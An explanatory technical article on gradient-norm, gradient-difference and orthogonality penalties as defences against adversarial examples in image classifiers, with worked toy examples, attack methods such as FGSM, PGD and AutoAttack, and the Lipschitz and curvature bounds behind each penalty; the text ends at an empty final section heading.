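# Gradient-norm, gradient-difference and orthogonality penalties as defences against adversarial examples

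## Adversarial examples and the three penalties

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered pictures until AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them all as ostriches, and they found a barely visible alteration that caused a wrong label for every network and every picture they studied. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on entirely different data.

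A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which is high when its answers are wrong. A penalty is an extra term in that loss. Researchers have tried three related penalties as defences. The gradient-norm penalty grows with how steeply the loss changes as the input changes. The gradient-difference penalty grows with how much that steepness differs between an input and a nearby point. The orthogonality penalty grows as the rows of each weight matrix get further from being perpendicular to each other and of length one. A matrix that meets this condition cannot stretch a small change into a larger one. Nearly all the evidence on these defences comes from image classifiers.

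### Measuring a small change

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation to this list, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size allowed. The size depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

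Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial examples formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a network assigns a picture x to its correct class c, a second picture z is adversarial when the network's highest score at z is for a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid picture, with every number between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, they mostly set ε, the budget, to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the ℓ∞ budget is much larger, at 0.3, because those images are close to pure black and white.

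An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a total change of about 1.74 in ℓ2 norm, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to shift a single number by half its full range, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the value of ε.

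### A classifier with two pixels

The quantities behind the penalties are easiest to see in a toy case. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.1,

answering "class A" when s is positive and "class B" when it is negative. The picture (0.6, 0.3) belongs to class A. Its score is 1.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the classifier is right.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does best by lowering x₁ by ε and raising x₂ by ε. This lowers the score by 7ε, where 7 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights (|3| + |−4|). With ε = 0.12, the picture becomes (0.48, 0.42) and the score drops to −0.14, so the classifier outputs "class B". An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does best by moving directly against the weight vector (3, −4). That vector has length 5, so the score falls by only 5ε and is still 0.1 at ε = 0.12. The attacks succeed when ε exceeds 0.1 for ℓ∞ and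 0.14 for ℓ2.

The 5 in this calculation is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values of W are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which equals the layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. The single-row matrix (3, −4) has one singular value, 5. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, ½) doubles any change in the first pixel and halves any change in the second, so its singular values are 2 and ½ and its spectral norm is 2.

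For a picture of class A, a common training loss is ℓ = log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.40 at the original picture. The input gradient, ∇ₓℓ, is the list of slopes of this loss with respect to each pixel, here (−1.00, 1.33). Its signs tell the attacker to lower x₁ and raise x₂. If the slopes stayed fixed, the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.12 would raise the loss by 0.12 × 2.33, to 0.68. The true loss at the attacked picture is 0.77 because of curvature, the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves. At the attacked picture, (0.48, 0.42), the gradient has grown to (−1.60, 2.14). The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, describes this change.

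With two pixels, the attacker needed a change that anyone could see. Real pictures are easier to attack because they have more pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with the same arithmetic. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. The paper's linear classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

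### Attacks, adversarial training and measures of accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size along the sign of the input gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x)).

On the two-pixel classifier this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ attack. On a deep network it is a guess, because the gradient may change direction along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

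xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₜ)) ),

where Π moves the result back to the nearest picture within the budget. The difference can be enormous. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM and 0.2% against PGD with 20 steps.

PGD is also the engine of the defence against which researchers usually compare the penalties. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary goal of a low average loss with a low average *worst-case* loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the weights θ and the perturbation δ:

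min over θ of the average, over training pictures, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ].

In practice, each training step runs a new attack on the current batch of pictures, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack. A low loss would guarantee safety if PGD found the exact inner maximum, but it only approximates it. Mądry and colleagues found its behaviour somewhat reassuring, because 100,000 random starting points around a single picture led to tightly clustered loss values with no outliers. Isolated worse points could still exist. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training comes with no guarantee.

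Testing has the same weakness as training, since a badly tuned attack makes a network look safe. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the tuning out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- The same version of PGD applied to a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The attack aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
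- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again aiming at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the network's scores and uses no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because one attack can fail where another succeeds. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs.

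Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a calculation proves safe, meaning that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The true share of safe, correctly classified pictures lies between certified accuracy, which is too low when the proof method fails on a safe picture, and robust accuracy, which is too high when the attack misses an adversarial example.

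### The three penalties in formulas

In each formula λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the ordinary loss. The gradient-norm penalty adds the size of the input gradient at each training picture, or its square:

λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖ or λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖².

Drucker and LeCun introduced the idea in the early 1990s, before the work on adversarial examples, as "double backpropagation", a way to make networks generalise better. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied it as a defence, using the squared ℓ2 norm. The choice of norm should depend on the attack. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, use the dual norm, which means the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. In the toy classifier, for example, the ℓ∞ attack moved the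 score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

The gradient-difference penalty adds the squared change in the input gradient between a picture x and a nearby point x′:

λ‖∇ₓℓ(x′) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖².

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set x′ = x + hz, where z is a direction in which they expect high curvature and h is a finite step length. The finite step matters for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. The scores of these networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but the gradient can still jump between pieces. Comparing gradients a finite distance apart detects the jump. The gradient-difference penalty is zero for a loss that rises steeply in a straight line. The gradient-norm penalty applies only at x, so the loss can still become steep a short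 distance away.

The orthogonality penalty adds, for each layer with weight matrix W, the squared distance between WWᵀ and the identity matrix I:

λ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F².

Here Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The term is zero exactly when the rows of W are perpendicular and of length one. It equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ, one for each row, so it discourages both shrinking and stretching. The matrix above with singular values 2 and ½ is penalised for both. A matrix with more rows than columns cannot have all its rows perpendicular, so the natural form is then WᵀW − I, which applies the same condition to the columns. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that a matrix meeting either condition has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Parseval Networks*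 (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the penalty to this field. It writes the product as WᵀW, but the constraint it describes is on the rows.

The gradient-norm and gradient-difference penalties require training pictures and their labels, and they act on the loss at or near those pictures. The orthogonality penalty requires only the weights, and it restrains amplification everywhere, including in directions in which no real pictures differ.

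A low penalty is not the same thing as a robust classifier, and the two-pixel case makes this concrete. Divide both weights and the constant 0.1 by 5. The score of every picture shrinks fivefold, no answer changes, and the smallest successful attack is exactly as large as before. The penalties, with λ = 1 and x′ at the picture that the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.12 produces, nevertheless collapse:

| Penalty | Original classifier | After dividing by 5 |
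|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm (squared ℓ2) | 2.75 | 0.22 |
| Gradient-difference | 1.03 | 0.002 |
| Orthogonality | 576 | 0 |

The ordinary loss on the picture meanwhile rises from 0.40 to 0.63. Any gain in robustness has to come from the next stage, when training lowers the loss again while the penalty keeps the slopes small. This moves the boundary between the classes away from the pictures. The bounds that justify the penalties all involve this gap between a picture's score and the score at which it would be misclassified.

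These penalty terms belong to a larger family. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) analysed gradient-norm and curvature penalties together with penalties on the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each network output with respect to each input.

### Two confusions of name

"Gradient penalty" can also refer to the gradient with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss changes when the weights change and the picture stays fixed. Penalties on this gradient are meant to improve generalisation, which is performance on new but unaltered data. In the toy classifier, the weight gradient is proportional to the picture, (0.6, 0.3), and has length 0.22. The input gradient is proportional to the weights, (3, −4), and has length 1.66. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues specify that their Hessian is with respect to the inputs.

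*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) restates a lemma that links the two gradients: the norm of the input gradient is at most a factor times the norm of the weight gradient. The factor depends on the size of the first layer's weights and on the batch of inputs. For the toy classifier, the factor is about 7.5 and the bound is exact, but when the factor is large, a small weight gradient does not guarantee a small input gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that researchers often study the two gradients in isolation, and that it remains theoretically unclear how controlling one carries over to the other.

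"Orthogonality" is a more confusing term, because several defences use it for a relation between different networks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, train a network so that its input gradients are perpendicular to those of a reference network. The defence is aimed at black-box attackers, who cannot inspect the network and instead prepare adversarial examples on a similar one, hoping that the examples transfer. They state that their orthogonality concerns gradients, not parameters. It does not limit the length of the gradient, so the network may remain just as sensitive to small input changes chosen by an attacker who can inspect it.

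Orthogonality is also used to defend ensembles, groups of networks that answer jointly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes LOTOS, a method that compares corresponding layers of two networks and makes the directions of greatest stretch in one layer perpendicular to those in the other, to stop one perturbation from fooling every member. *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* similarly promotes diverse gradient directions among the members. It calls its method "orthogonal to other defense strategies", meaning only that the defences can be combined. The orthogonality penalty in the formula above involves a single weight matrix in one network.

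### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about the penalties comes from mathematical proofs, training experiments, attacks by outsiders and certificates for particular networks. These kinds of evidence are about different things, and one can support a claim that another refutes.

A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but real networks may not meet them, or the bound may be too loose to matter. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers, with values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, these bounds allow the layers to amplify a change by up to about 790,000 times. This bound would have been just as valid if their attacks had failed because, as they stressed, a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out.

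In a training experiment, researchers train networks with and without a penalty and attack both. The result depends on the attack, which the designers of the defence usually choose themselves. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published work on defences. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Robustness claims for gradient penalties are especially suspect because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain close to the inputs. An outside attack can refute a claim of robustness if it succeeds, but if it fails, an untried attack might still succeed.

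A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change a particular network's answer on a particular picture. For the toy classifier, dividing the score of 0.7 by the Lipschitz constant of 5 proves that no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.14 can change the answer. Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability "logically independent". An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool without there being a practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny safe distances. A confidently wrong answer can also be certified, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

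Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

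## What mathematics says each penalty can guarantee

The guarantees behind all three penalties give a distance the picture can move without changing the network's answer. This distance is how much the loss must rise, or a score must fall, before the answer changes, divided by the fastest rate at which that loss or score can change as the picture moves. The gradient-norm penalty lowers this rate at the training picture, the gradient-difference penalty limits how quickly the rate grows nearby, and the orthogonality penalty limits the rate everywhere.

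### The first-order bound and the dual norm

Close to a picture x, the loss behaves roughly like a sloping plane. For a perturbation v,

ℓ(x + v) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·v + error,

where ∇ℓ(x) is the input gradient. The dot product multiplies each pixel's slope by the change in that pixel and adds up the results. Its largest possible value depends on the attacker's budget. An ℓ∞ attacker may move every number by ε, so the best plan is to move each one by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its slope, and the total is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker has a fixed length to share among all the pixels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best plan is to point v along the gradient, which contributes ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

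With ‖·‖* standing for the dual norm, the general bound is

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖v‖ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + error.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the rule for all ℓp norms in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A penalty against ℓp attacks should use the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The researchers point out that this dual norm appears only because the attacker adapts to the gradient. Under random noise, the contributions of different pixels would mostly cancel.

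Finlay and Oberman rearrange the bound into a safe distance. Let ℓ₀ be the value of the loss below which the answer is always correct, and let ω(ε) be the largest first-order error over all pictures and all perturbations of size up to ε. Then no adversarial example lies closer to x than ε, provided that

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε.

A model is therefore robust at x if the loss gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is large and both the gradient and the first-order error are small. Ordinary training widens the loss gap and the gradient-norm penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither directly controls the first-order error.

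The two-pixel classifier shows why the error matters. Its score at the picture was 0.7, and an ℓ∞ attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.1. If the loss is the negative of the score, the gap is 0.7, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 7 and the error is zero, so the bound gives exactly 0.1. With the logarithmic loss used in training, the gap is log 2 − 0.40 = 0.29 and the ℓ1 norm is 2.32. Ignoring the error would then give a safe distance of 0.125, which is a quarter too large.

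Finlay and Oberman also give a cruder bound, (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss over all inputs. It needs no error term because L accounts for the steepest slope anywhere. But nobody can compute L or ω(ε) exactly except for the simplest networks. They estimated both by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution, so the resulting bounds are heuristic and not guarantees for any particular picture. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the estimate based on L was useless because it allowed 100% error at every distance. The estimate based on ω(ε) was much closer to what attacks found, although it failed on some test pictures.

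### The penalty as a stand-in for adversarial training

The first-order bound does not settle whether to penalise the gradient's norm or its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the square from a softened form of adversarial training. Instead of a hard budget, the attacker may use a perturbation of any size but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ), so a larger δ means a stronger attacker. If C is the greatest curvature of the loss over all inputs, the first-order error is at most ½C‖v‖². Writing r for the size of the perturbation, the attacker's net gain is at most

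r‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ).

When δ is below 1/C, this is a downward parabola in r. Its peak is at r = δ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*/(1 − δC), and its height there is

(λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC).

Training with the squared penalty minimises an upper bound on the softened adversarial loss, whereas PGD training minimises only a lower bound on the hard-budget loss.

The weak point is C, a property of the network that changes during training. The method never measures C, because the trainer picks λ directly. Solving for δ gives δ = λ/(1 + λC), so the same penalty protects less when the loss is more curved. With λ = 1, it covers an attacker with δ = 1 if the loss has no curvature, but only δ = 0.1 if C is 9. The derivation also assumes that the network is twice differentiable, which ReLU networks are not.

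With a hard budget and negligible curvature, the worst loss is about ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, which leads to the unsquared penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connect this to training on an equal mix of clean pictures and one-step attacks. To first order, the average loss on such a mix is

ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖*,

so training on FGSM examples amounts to penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

They checked the correspondence by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, and with adversarial training using PGD or one-step attacks in both norms. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them, and every method gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The attacks were small, at 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The first-order approximation is usually more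 accurate at that scale, so the result is weak evidence about attacks of the usual size.

In the same experiment, penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient had almost the same effect as penalising its ℓ2 norm, once the strengths were rescaled. The two norms were nearly proportional across the trained networks, as they would be if the slopes at different pixels behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. Matching the penalty to the attack is correct in principle, but it made little difference here.

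### Random noise and the number of pixels

Training on noisy pictures also penalises gradients, but it protects against random noise, which is a much weaker threat than an adversary. Christopher Bishop proved in 1995 that training with small random noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method for making functions smoother. Finlay and Oberman describe the resulting term as a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient. Suppose the loss is (f − y)², where f is the network's output and y its target, and every pixel receives independent noise of variance σ². The noise is as likely to move f up as down, so its first-order effect on the average loss vanishes. Its squared effect remains and raises the average loss by about σ²‖∇f‖², plus a term that averages out when the network fits the data well.

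An attack changes a linear score more than random noise of the same length, and the ratio grows with the number of input values, d. Noise with standard deviation σ in each value has a length of about σ√d, but it typically moves the score f by only σ‖∇f‖₂. An attack of that length along the gradient moves it by σ√d‖∇f‖₂, which is √d times as far, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 values. A network can therefore classify visibly noisy pictures correctly and still fail under a tiny attack.

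Simon-Gabriel and colleagues asked how vulnerability depends on d. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for linear classifiers suggests that it grows in proportion to d, but this holds only if the average size of the weights stays the same as pictures get larger. In practice, engineers start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The sizes of d such weights add up to a total that grows as √d.

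Their theorems extend this to deep fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The main assumptions are that weights in different layers are independent, that each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient then grows as √d, almost regardless of the architecture. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many input values as a 32×32 image, so an untrained network would be about eight times as sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack of the same size.

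These assumptions describe a network before training, but the pattern also held after training in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The pictures were enlarged to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Training on PGD attacks slowed this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on clean pictures had started to fall.

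They also found that gradient norms fell on the training pictures during training but rose on the test pictures. This seriously limits what a gradient penalty can guarantee, because none of the bounds above implies that the gradient will be small at a picture the network was not trained on.

### What curvature adds

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the first-order error explicit by adding a quadratic term. They consider two classes and assume that, near x,

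ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian. Let c be the loss gap, let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the sharpest upward bend in any direction, and let u be the unit vector in that direction. Under this approximation, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r* that changes the answer satisfies

(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

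The lower bound comes from the worst case. A perturbation of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α from the slope and ½να² from the curvature. The attack fails while ‖g‖α + ½να² is below c, and setting this sum equal to c and solving for α gives the formula. The upper bound comes from moving along u until the loss has risen by c. That perturbation succeeds, so r* cannot be longer, though another direction may allow a shorter one.

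The lower bound is easiest to read with numbers. With a loss gap of 1, it gives these safe distances:

| Curvature ν | Gradient 1 | Gradient 0.5 | Gradient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

When the loss is linear, halving the gradient doubles the safe distance. With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 12, the safe distance is 0.33. Halving the gradient raises it only to 0.37, and removing the gradient raises it only to 0.41. Cutting the curvature to 4 while leaving the gradient at 1 raises it to 0.50. This is the argument for the gradient-difference penalty, since the gradient at the picture contributes only a minor part of the increase in loss an attacker can cause when the loss is strongly curved.

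The upper and lower bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, where 1 means parallel. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after extra training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The bounds are fairly close even at 0.43. With a gradient norm of 1, a gap of 1 and a curvature of 4, they put the size of the smallest attack between 0.50 and 0.61.

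Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that a nearly linear loss is good for robustness. The theorem's formula is consistent with both observations. A linear loss is dangerous if it is steep, and at any given steepness, upward curvature makes an attack easier.

If z is a random direction whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, the average of ‖Hz‖² equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Since ν² is one term in that sum, ν must be small if the average is small. The difference between the gradients at x + hz and x is approximately hHz, so penalising it over many random directions would limit every eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction for efficiency, which loses the guarantee for all the others, though they found that only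 a few eigenvalues are large.

A more basic limitation is that r* is the smallest attack on the quadratic approximation and may not be the smallest attack on the network. The lower bound is guaranteed to hold for the network if ν limits the curvature throughout the region the attacker can reach, because the slope then cannot grow faster than assumed. The Hessian at x alone does not establish such a limit.

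### Products of spectral norms

The orthogonality penalty avoids the problem of unseen places by bounding the slope over all possible inputs. The argument goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. Suppose that layer k multiplies its input by a matrix W_k, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU to each number. The constant cancels when two outputs are subtracted, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. So if the layer's input changes by r, its output changes by at most ‖W_k r‖, and this is at most ‖W_k‖·‖r‖, where ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm. The change then enters the next layer, which can amplify it again. For a network with K layers, the Lipschitz constant L therefore satisfies

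L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound but did not try it. Cisse and colleagues took up the idea with Parseval networks and explained why they required orthogonality. Holding each row of a matrix at length one does not keep the spectral norm at 1, because rows can reinforce each other. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length one has a spectral norm of 10. When rows of length one are perpendicular to each other, the spectral norm is exactly 1.

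An orthogonality penalty makes each weight matrix W only approximately orthogonal, and small errors compound with depth. If the Frobenius distance between WWᵀ and the identity is η, no singular value of W can exceed √(1 + η). With η = 0.1 in every layer, the product of these bounds is 1.6 for 10 layers and 3.8 for 28 layers.

The architecture also affects the Lipschitz bound. In a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1, each input value can enter up to 2k + 1 overlapping windows, so Cisse and colleagues divide the output by √(2k + 1). Residual networks add each block's input to its output, and Luo and colleagues show that such a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of its inner part. If the inner constant is 1, the bound allows ten blocks in a row to amplify a change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Cisse and colleagues replace these sums with weighted averages, which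 keep the bound at 1. Luo and colleagues explain that the standard self-attention layers of transformers, the networks behind large language models, have no finite bound that covers all inputs, because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

Orthogonality also restrains curvature if the activation functions are smooth. For a network with d layers, *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) bounds how fast the loss gradient can change by

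(‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + … + ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖).

For a ten-layer network, this bound on how fast the gradient can change is 10 if every layer has spectral norm 1, and about 2.1 million if every layer has spectral norm 2. No such bound can hold for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the boundaries between linear regions.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Cisse and colleagues use L to bound the average loss under attack:

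average adversarial loss ≤ average clean loss + κLε,

where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores, at most √2 for the usual logarithmic loss and ℓ2 attacks. This justifies making L small, but it is a weak statement about accuracy. A wrong answer costs at least log 2, or 0.69. With L = 1 and the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the bound lets the average loss rise by 0.71, which is enough for every answer to be wrong.

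A bound for each separate picture is more useful. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, define the margin M as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. They prove that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

M / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. To see where √2 comes from, let a be the drop in the correct score and b the rise in a rival's score. A perturbation v moves the whole list of scores by at most L‖v‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖v‖². The sum a + b, which eats into the margin, is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2·L‖v‖.

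The factor can make the certificate smaller than necessary. Suppose the two-pixel classifier outputs s for class A and a constant 0 for class B. The margin is 0.7 and L is 5, so the certificate is 0.099, although the boundary is 0.14 away. The gap arises because the formula allows for a rise in class B's score, which is constant here. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds each difference between two scores separately, and it gives the full 0.14.

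Brau and colleagues state the certificate for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, the denominator is 2L, with L measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Orthonormal rows do not keep this L small, because for a single layer it equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any row, and a row with n entries and an ℓ2 norm of 1 can have an ℓ1 norm as large as √n. Cisse and colleagues therefore aimed only for ℓ2 robustness. An ℓ2 certificate gives some ℓ∞ protection, but its radius must be at least 1.74 to cover a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

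The margin certificate holds at any picture, including those not seen in training, unlike the local gradient and curvature bounds. It still needs a large margin, which the orthogonality penalty does not directly create.

### Confident scores can hide a steep boundary

A small loss gradient can result from confidence alone. Take a linear classifier with a weight vector of length one, the loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a correctly classified picture with score s = 1. The boundary is at distance 1. Now multiply all scores by 10. Every answer stays the same, and so does the boundary, but the gradient at the picture becomes about 590 times smaller:

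| Quantity | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.27 | 0.00045 |
| Curvature of the loss at the picture | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| Safe distance ignoring curvature | 1.41 | 1,527 |
| Safe distance using curvature at the picture | 1.03 | 17.4 |
| Margin divided by Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| True distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |

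The scaled loss is almost flat around the picture and turns sharply upwards near the boundary, where its curvature reaches 25. The curvature theorem and the first-order estimate both fail here, because the Hessian at the picture does not reflect the curvature near the boundary. Using 25 in the formula as an upper bound on curvature across the whole region gives a safe distance of 0.24, which is valid but pessimistic. The margin certificate is unaffected, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow tenfold.

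Training partly rewards scaling up the scores, because larger scores reduce both the ordinary loss and the gradient penalty for a confidently correct picture. For pictures close to the boundary, larger scores increase the penalty. A tenfold scaling raises the gradient of a picture exactly on the boundary from 0.5 to 5. Whether the penalty produces real robustness therefore depends partly on how many training pictures remain near the boundary.

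Shrinking the scores can also lower the gradient without helping, as dividing the two-pixel classifier by 5 did. Finlay and Oberman use their bound to explain the effect of temperature in defensive distillation, an early defence that adjusts the "temperature" by which a network divides its scores before turning them into probabilities. The guaranteed distance (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L goes to zero at both extremes. A very high temperature makes all classes equally probable, so the loss gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) vanishes, while a very low one pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1, so the Lipschitz constant L goes to infinity.

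### Creases in ReLU networks

ReLU networks break the local arguments in a different way, because the second derivatives of their scores miss the creases. Consider a single input x and the score

s(x) = 1 − 100 · max(0, x − 0.01).

At x = 0 the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the two local bounds would place no limit on the safe distance, but the answer changes once x passes 0.02.

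A finite gradient difference can detect this only if the step crosses the crease. The slopes at 0 and 0.005 are equal, while those at 0 and 0.015 differ by 100, so the step length h determines which bends the penalty can detect. Finlay and Oberman's error term ω(ε) also covers creases, because it is defined using the values of the loss and does not require second derivatives. The Lipschitz argument also applies unchanged. The constant here is 100 and there is only one score, so the certified distance is 1/100, half the true distance of 0.02.

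### How loose the product bound can be

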